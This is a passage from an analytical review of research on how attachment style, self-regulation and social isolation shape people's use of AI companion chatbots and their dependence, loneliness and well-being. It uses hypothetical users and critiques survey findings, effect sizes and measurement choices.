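Attachment theory also suggests the opposite could happen. If anxious people demand more attention because they received inconsistent care, consistent replies might gradually teach them that they do not need to. In that case, Owen would ask once and put the phone away, and after some months he might not ask at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, note that new relationships can change a person's attachment, particularly in young adulthood.

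One obstacle is that Owen could learn that his companion always answers but learn nothing about his friends. Another is that a companion's consistency depends on the company that runs it. De Freitas suggests that updates may even cause anxious attachment by making once dependable support seem unreliable.

Researchers could tell the two outcomes apart by following Owen for some months. If the companion reinforces his worry, he should ask for reassurance more often and after shorter delays. If it calms him, he should ask less often. His anxiety about his friends should also fall, since otherwise the companion is only calming him while he waits.

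### Avoidant and secure users

Marta, a third imaginary user, is high in attachment avoidance. She is waiting for the result of a medical test and has told nobody. She can tell a companion because it will not bring the subject up at dinner or expect her to listen to its troubles next week. Psychologists who are hopeful about companions would say that having put her fear into words once, she may find it easier to tell her husband. But the relief may also remove her only reason for telling him, in which case he will know even less about her than before. Or she might never confide in a companion at all, because she finds it pointless to discuss feelings with software.

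Secure users such as Hannah already have people to turn to, so attachment theory suggests that they will treat a companion as an extra. Hannah might gain little, because her father and friends provide most of what it offers, or she might gain more than Owen and Marta, because she is readier to use what she has practised with real people. But the companion can still take up time she would have spent with her friends. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, regard the displacement of human relationships as the main concern for secure users.

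The theory is consistent with both amplification and compensation for each style, so only data can show which occurs. Most of the data come from one-time surveys.

### Anxiety, emotional attachment and problematic use

The clearest link between attachment anxiety and harm comes from a study in China. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) analysed answers from 504 adults, mostly young, who had used any kind of conversational AI. Participants rated six statements about attachment anxiety and six about problematic use, such as having tried to cut down without success. The two scores correlated at 0.48.

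Heng and Zhang proposed that emotional attachment to the AI is a mediator, meaning a step through which one thing affects another. In their account, anxious people become attached to the chatbot and then lose control of their use. Their coefficients divide the link into two parts:

total link = direct link + (anxiety to attachment × attachment to problematic use)

0.260 = 0.089 + (0.445 × 0.384)

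In Heng and Zhang's study, each extra point of attachment anxiety was associated with 0.260 more points of problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.445 more points of emotional attachment. Each extra point of emotional attachment was associated with 0.384 more points of problematic use. The association through emotional attachment is therefore 0.171 (0.445 × 0.384), or about two-thirds of the total. Heng and Zhang report 38.7%, which does not follow from these coefficients.

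The figures apply to people with an average anthropomorphic tendency, meaning how inclined they are to see human qualities in nonhuman things. This tendency moderated the link between attachment anxiety and problematic use. The coefficients imply that an extra point of attachment anxiety went with about 0.42 more points of problematic use among people one standard deviation above the average tendency, but only 0.10 more among people one standard deviation below it. In the lower group, the direct link was close to zero, so emotional attachment accounted for nearly all of the 0.10-point association. If Owen and an equally anxious friend both use companions, but only Owen sees human qualities in his, these results suggest that Owen is more likely to have trouble stopping.

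However, the survey cannot establish the order of events. People who cannot stop using a chatbot may come to feel attached to it, which would produce much the same results. Similarly, the scale for anthropomorphic tendency included the statement "I think AI is alive", which a person might come to agree with after a year of nightly conversations. Emotional attachment and problematic use also correlated at 0.80, so the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing.

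Heng and Zhang did not measure attachment avoidance, so some of the effect they attribute to anxiety may be due to avoidance. They also note that attachment anxiety predicts problematic use of smartphones and online games. Anxiously attached people may therefore have a general difficulty limiting their use, rather than one specific to chatbots. The average score for problematic chatbot use was 2.1 out of 5, so the typical participant reported little of it.

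### How anxious people use chatbots

Wang and colleagues at the University of Washington surveyed 168 frequent ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 short messages from the 105 who provided usable chat histories. Most participants were not looking for a companion. In a sample of messages, 59% of those from highly anxious users were requests for technical or homework help, compared with 77% of those from highly avoidant users.

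Users with more anxious attachment still reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT, measured by whether they felt understood by it, felt relief after discussing personal matters with it, and found it easier to share struggles with it than with people. The standardised coefficient was 0.43 for anxiety, a fairly strong link for this kind of research, and 0.01 for avoidance. Anxious users also used more emotional words and wrote "I" and "me" more often. One typed, "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it".

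Trust in ChatGPT's information rose with attachment anxiety (0.27) and fell with avoidance (−0.15). The finding about anxiety is uncertain because Ciriello and colleagues cite experiments in which participants trusted AI less when researchers activated their attachment anxiety. A temporary feeling of insecurity and a lasting trait may have different effects, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

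The same study found little evidence that anxious people use chatbots more. Anxiety was almost unrelated to the number of messages (a correlation of 0.05) or words (0.07). Anxious users were also not significantly more worried about relying on ChatGPT too heavily, but this result is inconclusive because the coefficient was 0.18 and the researchers asked only one question, about relying on it "for tasks". The question also measured worry, and people can be dependent on something without worrying about it.

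Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, found no link with frequency either. In December 2025 they surveyed 361 American chatbot users, about half of them aged 18 to 24 and the rest 48 to 54. The younger group was more anxious, used chatbots more often and found them more comforting. Within each age group, however, more anxious people did not use chatbots more often. In the younger group, each extra point of anxiety was associated with a change of −0.01 on a five-point frequency scale. The 95% confidence interval, −0.15 to 0.13, is consistent with only a small link in either direction.

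Greenwood and Shang also asked separately about comfort (for example, whether chatbots were a great source of emotional support) and ease (whether the person could be more open with a chatbot than with people). Attachment anxiety was weakly related to ease, with a correlation of 0.15 after adjusting for age, but was not significantly related to comfort. This null result is less certain, because the interval for the younger group (−0.08 to 0.41 on a seven-point scale) is compatible with either no link or a modest one.

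This fits the beginning of the anxious pathway better than the rest. Owen may find it easier to ask a chatbot his question than to ask a friend, as the pathway requires. The survey found no sign that he gets more comfort from the answer than other people do, or that he comes back more often. The pathway could still be right, because it requires Owen to feel some relief, but not more than other people feel. And a question about how often someone uses chatbots covers every use, including recipes and essays, so he could ask for reassurance twice as often without his total changing much.

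Wang and colleagues found a strong link with feeling understood and relieved, but Greenwood and Shang found none with comfort. This discrepancy is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues recruited only frequent users and asked about attachment to romantic partners, whereas Greenwood and Shang included occasional users and asked about close relationships in general. Either difference could be responsible, or the true strength of the link may lie between the two results.

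### Loneliness and intimacy

Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 AI companion users, most of them from online Replika communities. More than half talked to their companion several times a day, and 26% described it as a romantic partner. The researchers examined whether lonelier users felt more intimate with their companion, and whether this depended on attachment style. They measured intimacy with statements such as "My AI companion cares deeply for me."

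The study sorted people into four attachment styles. In the table, the slope is the expected change in intimacy for each extra point of loneliness. Intimacy and loneliness are both scored from 1 to 7.

| Style | High in | Share of users | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Neither | 55.2% | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.02 |
| Avoidant | Avoidance | 10.1% | 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| Anxious | Anxiety | 18.1% | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
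| Ambivalent | Both | 16.6% | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.47 |

Among avoidant and ambivalent users, those who were lonelier felt more intimate with their companion. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that avoidant people can accept closeness when they control it and it carries little risk. They also write that lonelier secure users felt less intimate, but the intervals for secure and anxious users both include zero, so there may be no link in either group.

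In this survey, "ambivalent" people are high in both anxiety and avoidance, the combination that popular writing calls fearful. Many readers will take the word to mean the same as "anxious", because psychologists also use it for the infants whom Ainsworth called anxious-resistant. The distinction matters because an anxious man who is comfortable with closeness can ask his girlfriend for reassurance. Someone who wants reassurance just as much but finds closeness threatening may not be able to ask anyone, so a chatbot could appeal to them more.

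The data are too limited to show that the two groups differ. Their slopes differ by 0.16 and the intervals overlap widely, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The same applies to the difference between avoidant and anxious users, and the avoidant group contained only about 28 people.

It is also unclear how Ciriello and colleagues sorted people into attachment styles. They say they divided people at the median, which should leave about half the sample high in anxiety and about half high in avoidance. But the shares in the table add up to only 35% and 27%, so the dividing lines were probably somewhere else. Wang and colleagues also used a median split to describe their participants, and counted just 27% as secure. Many of the people Ciriello and colleagues called secure might have been labelled differently in the Seattle study. Continuous scores for anxiety and avoidance, which Fraley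 recommends, would have prevented this problem, and including the product of the two scores would have captured the fearful combination, which is high in both.

In another survey, Nuo Cheng and colleagues (2026) developed a scale of attachment to AI and tested it on 375 people. Attachment anxiety predicted more attachment to AI (0.44) and avoidance predicted less (−0.53). This is compatible with the finding about avoidant users, because the scale measures how attached people are, while the slopes in the table measure how much intimacy rises with loneliness. If avoidant users' intimacy rose from 2 to 4 as they became lonelier, while secure users stayed at 5, the avoidant users would have the steeper slope but still be less close to their companion at every level of loneliness. The samples may also have differed, since avoidant people who find a chatbot's affection unpleasant are unlikely to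 join a Replika forum.

For *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates about their use of ChatGPT. All were regular users and in romantic relationships. A securely attached student called it "a tool I use to help me get my thoughts together" and said it would not replace talking to a partner. Avoidant students used it to avoid being vulnerable, and one conceded that it might be a "crutch". Marta would be doing the same if her companion helped her to withdraw, but the study is too small to show how common this is.

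Three of the students considered themselves secure, three avoidant and one a mixture of the two, so the study included no self-described anxious users. The students chose their own style after the interviewer described the options, just before the questions about ChatGPT. They may have looked for examples that fit the style they had just chosen.

### Which studies measured benefit or harm

Feeling close to a companion can be good or bad for a user. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. In Kasturiratna and Hartanto's five studies, with 1,259 participants, people who were more attached to AI were lonelier and more anxiously attached, but also reported more positive well-being. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether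 a companion helps or harms by measuring closeness alone.

| Study | Closeness, trust or use | Benefit or harm, as users reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Heng and Zhang | Emotional attachment | Problematic use |
| Wang and colleagues | Emotional engagement, trust, number of messages | Relief, feeling more capable, worry about reliance |
| Greenwood and Shang | Frequency, ease | Comfort |
| Ciriello and colleagues | Intimacy | None |
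| Nuo Cheng and colleagues | Attachment to AI, intentions | None |
| Lin and Hou | Students' descriptions of their use | None |

Ciriello and colleagues measured loneliness but treated it as a reason for intimacy, not a result of it. Their recommendation that companies protect avoidant and ambivalent users from growing dependent may be sensible, but they did not measure dependence. Wang and colleagues found that anxious users felt more capable with ChatGPT's help and avoidant users less so. This perceived benefit mostly concerns learning and complex tasks and has little to do with companionship.

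Heng and Zhang's survey is the only one in the table to link attachment style to a clear harm. It is evidence that anxious users are worse off than other users, but not that the chatbot widened the gap, because the survey had no earlier scores and no comparison group of non-users. A randomised trial that recorded attachment before the first chat would be a better test.

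## How self-regulation shapes use and dependence

Owen worries about losing his friends, and he also has trouble putting his phone down. That trouble alone could explain his late nights with the companion, and Heng and Zhang's survey did not rule this out. Researchers who studied heavy internet use in the early 2000s developed a theory of how people lose control over their use of a medium they enjoy, and some psychologists now apply it to chatbots.

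### From preference to harm

People normally regulate their habits by noticing what they are doing, comparing it with what they meant to do, and adjusting. The communication researcher Robert LaRose argued that media use becomes a problem when this process weakens, which he called deficient self-regulation. Most media habits, such as reading the news over breakfast, never become a problem. LaRose thought the risk begins when a habit becomes someone's main or only way to relieve stress, loneliness or low mood.

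Caplan (2010), in *Generalized Problematic Internet Use Scale 2 (GPIUS 2)*, combined this idea with an earlier model of pathological internet use. The result has four steps:

1. A person comes to prefer socialising online because it feels safer and more comfortable than meeting face to face.
2. They go online to manage their mood.
3. Their self-regulation weakens. They keep thinking about going online when they are offline (preoccupation), and find it hard to stop once they have started (compulsive use).
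4. Their use causes harm, such as missed engagements.

Owen's winter fits this model well. In January he finds it easier to complain to his companion than to his friends, who have already heard a lot about the break-up. Soon he opens the app whenever he feels low. With better self-control he would like the companion just as much, but he could put up with a bad mood until it passed or a friend was free, and the app would remain one of several remedies.

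By February he is thinking about the chat during meetings and typing past midnight. Self-control would help most directly at this stage, because he could close the app at eleven when he notices that he had meant to go to bed. In March he is so tired that he skips a friend's birthday dinner. He could still review his use and set himself a limit. If he feels guilty and turns to the companion for comfort instead, the harm from using it gives him another reason to use it.

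*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed teenagers' posts about using Character.AI too much. The most common theme was wanting to continue while feeling bad about it. In 12.6% of cases the teenager put the app before everything else, and in 5% they had given up hobbies. These teenagers could evidently still notice and judge their behaviour, and struggled only to change it. The figures do not measure how common such problems are, because the teenagers posted about problems they already had. For scale, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, though people can be attached to a chatbot without losing control of their use.

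Fröbel, Louis and Kenning, in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*, tested a version of the model on 280 Replika users and 274 Character.AI users. They measured a preference for the relationship with the chatbot instead of a preference for online company. The table shows their coefficients for each link.

| Link | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preference → managing mood | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Preference → deficient self-regulation | 0.88 | 0.95 |
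| Managing mood → deficient self-regulation | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Deficient self-regulation → pathological use | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Three of the four links held up in both samples. The missing one runs from using the chatbot to feel better to losing control of that use, and LaRose's account depends most on this link. Seeking comfort from a companion may be harmless in itself. Alternatively, because people who preferred the chatbot also tended to use it to manage their mood, the analysis may have been unable to separate the effects of the two. *Reliability, factor structure, and criterion validity* found that Caplan's full model fit social media use among Chinese students, so the link may be missing only for chatbots or only in these two samples.

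The last link was stronger among lonely users. For Replika, it was 0.64 among lonelier people and 0.43 among the rest; for Character.AI, it was 0.94 and 0.51. If the model's order of events is correct, poor control harms lonely users more, perhaps because fewer people interrupt them or invite them out.

*Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which many people had found willpower insufficient to control their chatbot use. Those hooked on role-play did better when they took up drawing or writing fan fiction, and those attached to a companion did best when they reconnected with old friends or made new ones. These are users' own accounts, but they suggest that control depends partly on having something else to turn to.

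### Facing a feeling or avoiding it

A companion may also affect how well a person handles emotions. One evening Owen sees a photograph of his friends at a restaurant dinner he wasn't invited to. He tells the companion that he is furious. It asks what bothers him most, and after a couple of attempts he writes that he is hurt because he thinks they have had enough of him. When it asks whether there could be another reason, he remembers that he turned down their last two invitations. He goes to bed calmer, having named his feeling more precisely and reinterpreted the event, a step psychologists call reappraisal.

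In the morning he might message one of the friends and ask to come along next time, in which case the conversation helped him face the feeling. Or he might feel that the matter is settled, say nothing, and open the app again when the next photograph appears. Then the conversation helped him avoid doing anything about the feeling. The transcript is the same either way, so a researcher with only the chat logs could not tell which had happened.

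After some months of such evenings, Owen might score better on some parts of the Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale and worse on others. He could be better at knowing what he feels but less able to bear it without the chatbot.

A survey of 1,381 people by Zou, Liu and Lin, *The influence of individuals’ emotional involvement and perceived roles of AI chatbots*, offers some evidence that chatbots can help. People who were more emotionally involved with a chatbot confided in it more deeply, and those who confided more deeply were more confident that they could handle their emotions. However, this confidence may not reflect actual skill, and people who are already at ease with their feelings may find it easier to confide.

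Most of the evidence on avoidance comes from research on general internet use. Ellwood (2022), in *Longitudinal study reveals how using the internet as a form of escape*, reports that people who tended to go online to escape their worries had more problematic use and more depression on average, although the escape seemed harmless in the short term. This finding may not apply to companions, because Owen at least talked about the photograph, while someone who scrolls to avoid thinking about a debt is not talking about it.

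Standard questionnaires are also poorly suited to the question. *Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)* points out that they cover people's general strategies but not AI's role in them. A person who can reconsider an upsetting event alone could therefore get the same score as someone who can do it only with a chatbot. According to the paper, the evidence that AI helps people regulate their emotions is preliminary.

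### The survey of 404 users

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes examined use, loss of control and loneliness together in 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. More than three-quarters kept their sessions under half an hour. Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason for starting, and companionship made up only 12% of the reasons people gave.

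People with longer sessions were very slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, which amounts to about 1% of the variation in loneliness, and there was no significant link with how often people used the chatbot. Liu and colleagues then put session length into an equation with other traits and circumstances:

| Predictor | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) | 0.36 |
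| Size of social network | −0.32 |
| Problematic chatbot use | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
| Session length | 0.06 (not significant) |

The full equation, which had a few more terms, explained about half of the variance in loneliness. That is a high share, mostly because worriers and people with few friends tend to be lonely whether or not they use a chatbot.

Liu and colleagues found an indirect link between session length and loneliness, through problematic use. People with longer sessions had more trouble controlling their use, and people with more trouble were lonelier. By this path, sessions one standard deviation longer went with 0.018 standard deviations more loneliness (95% interval 0.003 to 0.040). When they added a second path, through the size of people's social networks, the total indirect link was no longer significant.

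*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* interprets the result as a sign that intense use may lead to problem behaviours that deepen loneliness. The result could just as well mean that lonely people lose control of their use and so stay online longer. A later study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that more chatbot use predicted more loneliness on one measure but not on a broader one.

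In the survey, social attraction to a close person appeared to moderate the link between session length and loneliness, though the evidence was borderline. Based on the coefficients, sessions one standard deviation longer went with 0.11 standard deviations more loneliness among people whose attraction to someone close was one standard deviation above average, but only 0.01 more among people one standard deviation below average. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who value someone's company may experience time with a chatbot as time lost with that person. This result concerns relationships, however, and provides little evidence about self-regulation.

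The seven profiles are more informative on that point. The last three columns of the table show how many standard deviations each group's average is above or below the average for the whole sample.

| Profile | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23.0% | 0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18.3% | 0.68 | −0.24 | 0.75 |
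| Lonely light | 14.6% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate | 13.6% | −0.27 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-wary light | 11.9% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent | 10.9% | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged light | 7.7% | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The lonely moderate users had shorter sessions than average but the second-highest problematic use, so time spent is a poor guide to loss of control. The fulfilled dependent users had the longest sessions and the most problematic use, yet they said the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. Liu and colleagues compare these users to keen gamers who benefit from being absorbed in a game.

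These groups overlap too much to be natural types. The silhouette score, one measure of how well groups separate, is close to 1 when groups are distinct. Here it was −0.04, which means the average person sat nearer to another group than to their own. Someone with slightly different answers could easily have landed in a different group.

The survey also did not measure trait self-control directly. Its closest measure was conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and diligent. Less conscientious people were lonelier (a correlation of −0.34), but the final equation included neither conscientiousness nor its product with session length.

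### Stumbling into emotional support

Caplan's chain begins with a preference, which a user may acquire without meaning to. Shi, Fang and colleagues argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that people seldom set out to find comfort in an AI. For example, someone asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email to a colleague, mentions how angry they are, and gets a sympathetic reply. The experience is better than they expected, so they are more likely to choose the AI over a friend the next time they are upset. The more often they do this, the more trouble it seems to go back to friends who may be busy or tired. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones.

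Their main evidence is a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Researchers assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for AI rose 11.6% and preference for humans fell 10.3%. In the group that chose its own topics, preference for AI rose 9.5% and preference for humans fell 5.4%. The non-personal group hardly changed.

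Because the researchers assigned the topics, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations change what people say they prefer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain whether people act on those preferences. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the same trial, found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first step of Caplan's chain can apparently occur without the later ones, at least within four weeks.

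If Shi and colleagues are right, self-control offers less protection than one might expect. It helps people resist things they recognise as temptations. Owen knows at midnight that he ought to be asleep, but someone who wants help with an email has nothing to resist, and it makes sense for them to return to a source of help that worked. Hannah can easily close an app at ten, but she might still gradually start telling it things she used to tell her friends.

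However, a change of preference can reflect learning rather than a failure of self-control, as when a patient finds a better doctor and stops seeing the old one. The change becomes a problem if people end up in a situation they would not have chosen, such as having no one to call in a crisis.

Research on social media suggests that people are bad at anticipating dependence. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which people who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Participants who could set limits on their future screen time cut it substantially. But people gave little thought to how habits form and were only partly aware of their own self-control problems, and limits help only those who realise they need them. Shi and colleagues propose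 that chatbots notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, which would at least give them a chance to decide whether to continue.

### Self-regulation as a moderator

If self-control protects people, an hour a day with a companion should do less harm to those with good self-control than to others. To test this, researchers would have to measure self-control before people start using a companion and then test the product of use and self-control, as in the moderation model. No published study appears to have done this for self-control or emotion regulation. The belief that they moderate a companion's effects is mostly inferred from their correlations with problematic use.

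Researchers have had opportunities to study how self-regulation affects AI companion use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* began with a long survey on topics including personality, mental health, social competence, self-esteem and loneliness, but its list of measures includes neither self-control nor emotion regulation. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* interprets adolescents' reliance on AI partly in terms of emotion regulation, but the researchers did not measure their emotion regulation strategies. *Harnessing Self-Control and AI* does propose self-control as a moderator, but of ChatGPT's effects on students' academic well-being.

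The closest study, *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 400 undergraduates at a university in western China, using separate questionnaires for general self-control and problematic use of conversational AI. Students with better self-control reported fewer problems (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this link remained (−0.23) when the researchers accounted for loneliness and social anxiety.

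This makes self-control a predictor of problematic use, which is different from a moderator. Suppose that on a 100-point scale of problems, people with high self-control score 20 and people with low self-control score 30, whether or not they have a companion. Self-control would predict problems well, but the companion would have no effect on either group.

Li, Shi and colleagues also model self-control as a mediator. They propose that loneliness and social anxiety use up the mental effort people need to control themselves, which leads to problematic use. The paths through self-control made up about 15% of the total link between loneliness and problematic use. If loneliness and social anxiety do weaken self-control, then self-control scores, like attachment scores, may already have changed after months of companion use.

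Using the companion could also strengthen or weaken self-control. Tilo Hartmann and his co-authors note that heavy media use after a loss of self-control may be an attempt to restore it. They surveyed 395 people in two waves and found that those whose leisure activities met basic psychological needs, such as feeling competent or close to others, had more self-control at the end of the evening. A pleasant half-hour with a companion might therefore make it easier for Owen to go to bed on time.

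*Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* used a better design to study other media, measuring adolescents' impulsivity first and their problems with screens later. Adolescents high in urgency, the tendency to act rashly when emotional, went on to report more problematic gaming (0.08), social media use (0.05) and phone use (0.10). These links are much weaker than the −0.35 among the Chinese students. The studies differ in many ways, but a survey that measures self-control and problematic use at the same time may well exaggerate how well self-control predicts such use.

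General self-control may also be the wrong thing to measure. *What role do self-regulatory mechanisms play in the risky use* found that adolescents with low self-control used the internet more excessively, but notes that good general self-control does not guarantee good control of digital media use. A person might save money and go running every morning and still be unable to leave a conversation with an AI companion unfinished.

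### When poor control is part of the outcome

Even the correlation between self-control and problematic use is hard to interpret, because many scales of problematic use partly measure poor control. Caplan's questionnaire, which Liu and colleagues adapted for chatbots, has 15 statements rated from 1 to 8. Three are about control, such as "I find it difficult to control my Internet use," three are about harm, and the rest cover preference, mood and preoccupation.

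Two hypothetical users, Hannah and Owen, give the same ratings on 12 of the statements, and both give the three on harm a 1, the lowest rating. On each of the three about control, Hannah answers 2 and Owen answers 7. Owen's total is 15 points higher, although neither has come to any harm. A researcher who also gave them a general self-control questionnaire would find that the person with less self-control had more problematic use, but would learn only that Owen describes himself consistently on both questionnaires.

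A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let a scale consist of two equal halves, one about control and one about harm, that are unrelated to each other. Suppose that poor self-control correlates at 0.6 with the first half and not at all with the second. Its correlation with the total is then

0.6 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.42

This is larger than the correlation among the Chinese students, even though self-control in the example has nothing to do with harm. Real scales are messier, but their overlap is easy to find. The Chinese students rated six statements about problematic use, including one about spending a lot of time thinking about conversational AI. Caplan would count that as preoccupation, and so as a sign of deficient self-regulation. Heng and Zhang's statement about failed attempts to cut down is another example.

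Measures of dependence also overlap with emotion regulation. The dependence items in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* cover difficulty stopping and difficulty managing emotions without AI. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* combines loss of control, withdrawal-like distress, and one-sided attachment in a single outcome. A person could score high on such a scale by being impulsive or by being very fond of the chatbot.

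Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) repeatedly found this kind of mixture in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, their review of 37 studies of problematic AI use. One scale included both "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and statements about finding it difficult to stop. They add that most scales borrow their criteria from research on behavioural addictions, and so tend to assume rather than test that heavy AI use works like gambling or gaming. Yan recommends treating what people seek from a chatbot and how well they control their use as separate questions.

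Caplan's own model avoids the worst of the circularity because it keeps the statements about control separate from those about harm. But people who say they cannot control their internet use may also be quick to blame it for their other troubles. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring general self-control before the first chat and choosing outcome measures that do not refer to control, such as hours of sleep or the number of friends a person saw that month. If Owen's sleep then fell more than that of equally heavy users with better self-control, researchers would have learned something new from his initial self-control score.

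## Whether isolated users gain more or less

A companion's effect on Owen may also depend on who else he can talk to. If he has nobody, a chatbot that answers every night might make his life better, or it might lead him to stop looking for anyone. To find out which is more common, researchers test whether offline support, meaning the people a user can rely on outside the chatbot, moderates the effect.

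### The social inequality framework

In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that people with close family and friends tend to use an AI companion to supplement those relationships, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation or to cope with stress until a friend is free. People who are lonely, isolated or short of mental health care are more likely to use one instead of human contact. They then get less practice with people and their social skills decline, which the researchers call social deskilling. This account comes from SmarterArticles' summary of the statement that accompanied the paper.

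Hannah's three evenings of rehearsal are a clear example of supplementing. Owen started out with friends, but if he continues not to call them, he may get worse at it, and the companion will seem even easier by comparison.

The paper offers a framework for organising earlier studies. Its authors do not claim to have settled cause and effect, so each part of the argument needs its own evidence. Deskilling is the hardest part to test, because researchers would have to measure people's social skills before they start using a companion and again months later. Companions could also have the opposite effect. A shy man who has practised small talk with a chatbot for a month may be more willing to try it with a colleague.

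Another difficulty for the framework is that isolated people have less human contact to lose. Someone who sees friends for ten hours a week can give up five of them to a companion, which is impossible for someone who sees nobody. If only the number of hours mattered, substitution should harm well-connected people more. The framework can be right only if each lost hour matters so much more to isolated people that they still end up worse off.

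The effect on an isolated person also depends on what they would do without the app. A companion may be a poor replacement for a friend but better than spending the evening alone. SmarterArticles reports that in the survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, most of them lonely, 30 said without being prompted that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that Replika was responsible. But if even some of these students were right, a few of the loneliest users gained a great deal.

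The Singapore researchers borrow a model from safety science in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. They consider the gap in regulation the most urgent, because many countries treat companions as ordinary consumer apps. Their recommendations include age-appropriate design, limits on manipulative features and mandatory procedures for users in crisis. These measures could be worthwhile even if isolated users were at no greater risk than others.

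### The Character.AI survey

A survey of Character.AI users tests part of this argument. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and three colleagues released it as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, in August 2026. Robert Kraut, who led the studies of the early internet, is a co-author.

The researchers recruited 1,131 Americans who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. In the final version, 237 of them also donated chat logs. The survey took about ten minutes.

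The researchers measured well-being by averaging participants' answers to six questions, one each on life satisfaction, good mood, bad mood, loneliness, social support and belonging. They measured network size by asking how many relatives and how many friends participants felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. Each of these two questions had six answer options, from none to nine or more, and the researchers added the two scores. The average total was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

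If the answers are scored from 1 to 6, as they are in the matching question about chatbots, an average participant could confide in about two relatives and two friends. Someone one standard deviation below average had about one of each, and someone one standard deviation above had three or four of each. So even the "small networks" in this study include people to confide in. A person with nobody to confide in would score 2, almost two standard deviations below average, so the survey provides only weak evidence about complete isolation.

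Only one of the seven questions in the "intensity" scale is about time spent per day. Others cover whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, whether they feel out of touch after a while without them, and how many chatbots they could talk to about private matters. Someone who chats for twenty minutes a day but would be sorry to lose the app could therefore score higher than someone who chats for two hours out of boredom.

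### Companionship use and lower well-being

Yutong Zhang and colleagues measured companionship use in three ways and got very different results. Only 11.8% of participants chose social contact, rather than something else such as entertainment, as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51.1% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot in a few keywords. Among those who donated chat logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

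No measure is obviously the right one. The first could miss many people who are embarrassed to say they want company from a chatbot. The third may include too many. In one donated chat, the user and the chatbot played a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies and were talking intimately. A classifier might well count this as companionship, although the user may just enjoy fantasy stories.

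In the final version of the paper, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users, after adjustment for intensity of use and background characteristics. In the preprint, the gap was 0.47, the same as the gap between single participants and those in relationships, so it is considerable by that standard.

Selection could explain much of this result. Half of the well-being questions are about loneliness, support and belonging. Lonely people who downloaded Character.AI for company would have scored low on these from the start.

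The next table gives the preprint's coefficients for each measure of companionship use. The second column is the overall link with well-being, and the columns after it show how that link changes with intensity, willingness to disclose personal matters, and network size.

| Measure of companionship | Link with well-being | × intensity | × self-disclosure | × network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.47 | −0.30 (significant) | −0.38 (significant) | 0.07 |
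| Description of the chatbot | −0.32 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Share of donated chats | −0.27 | −0.13 | No estimate | −0.02 |

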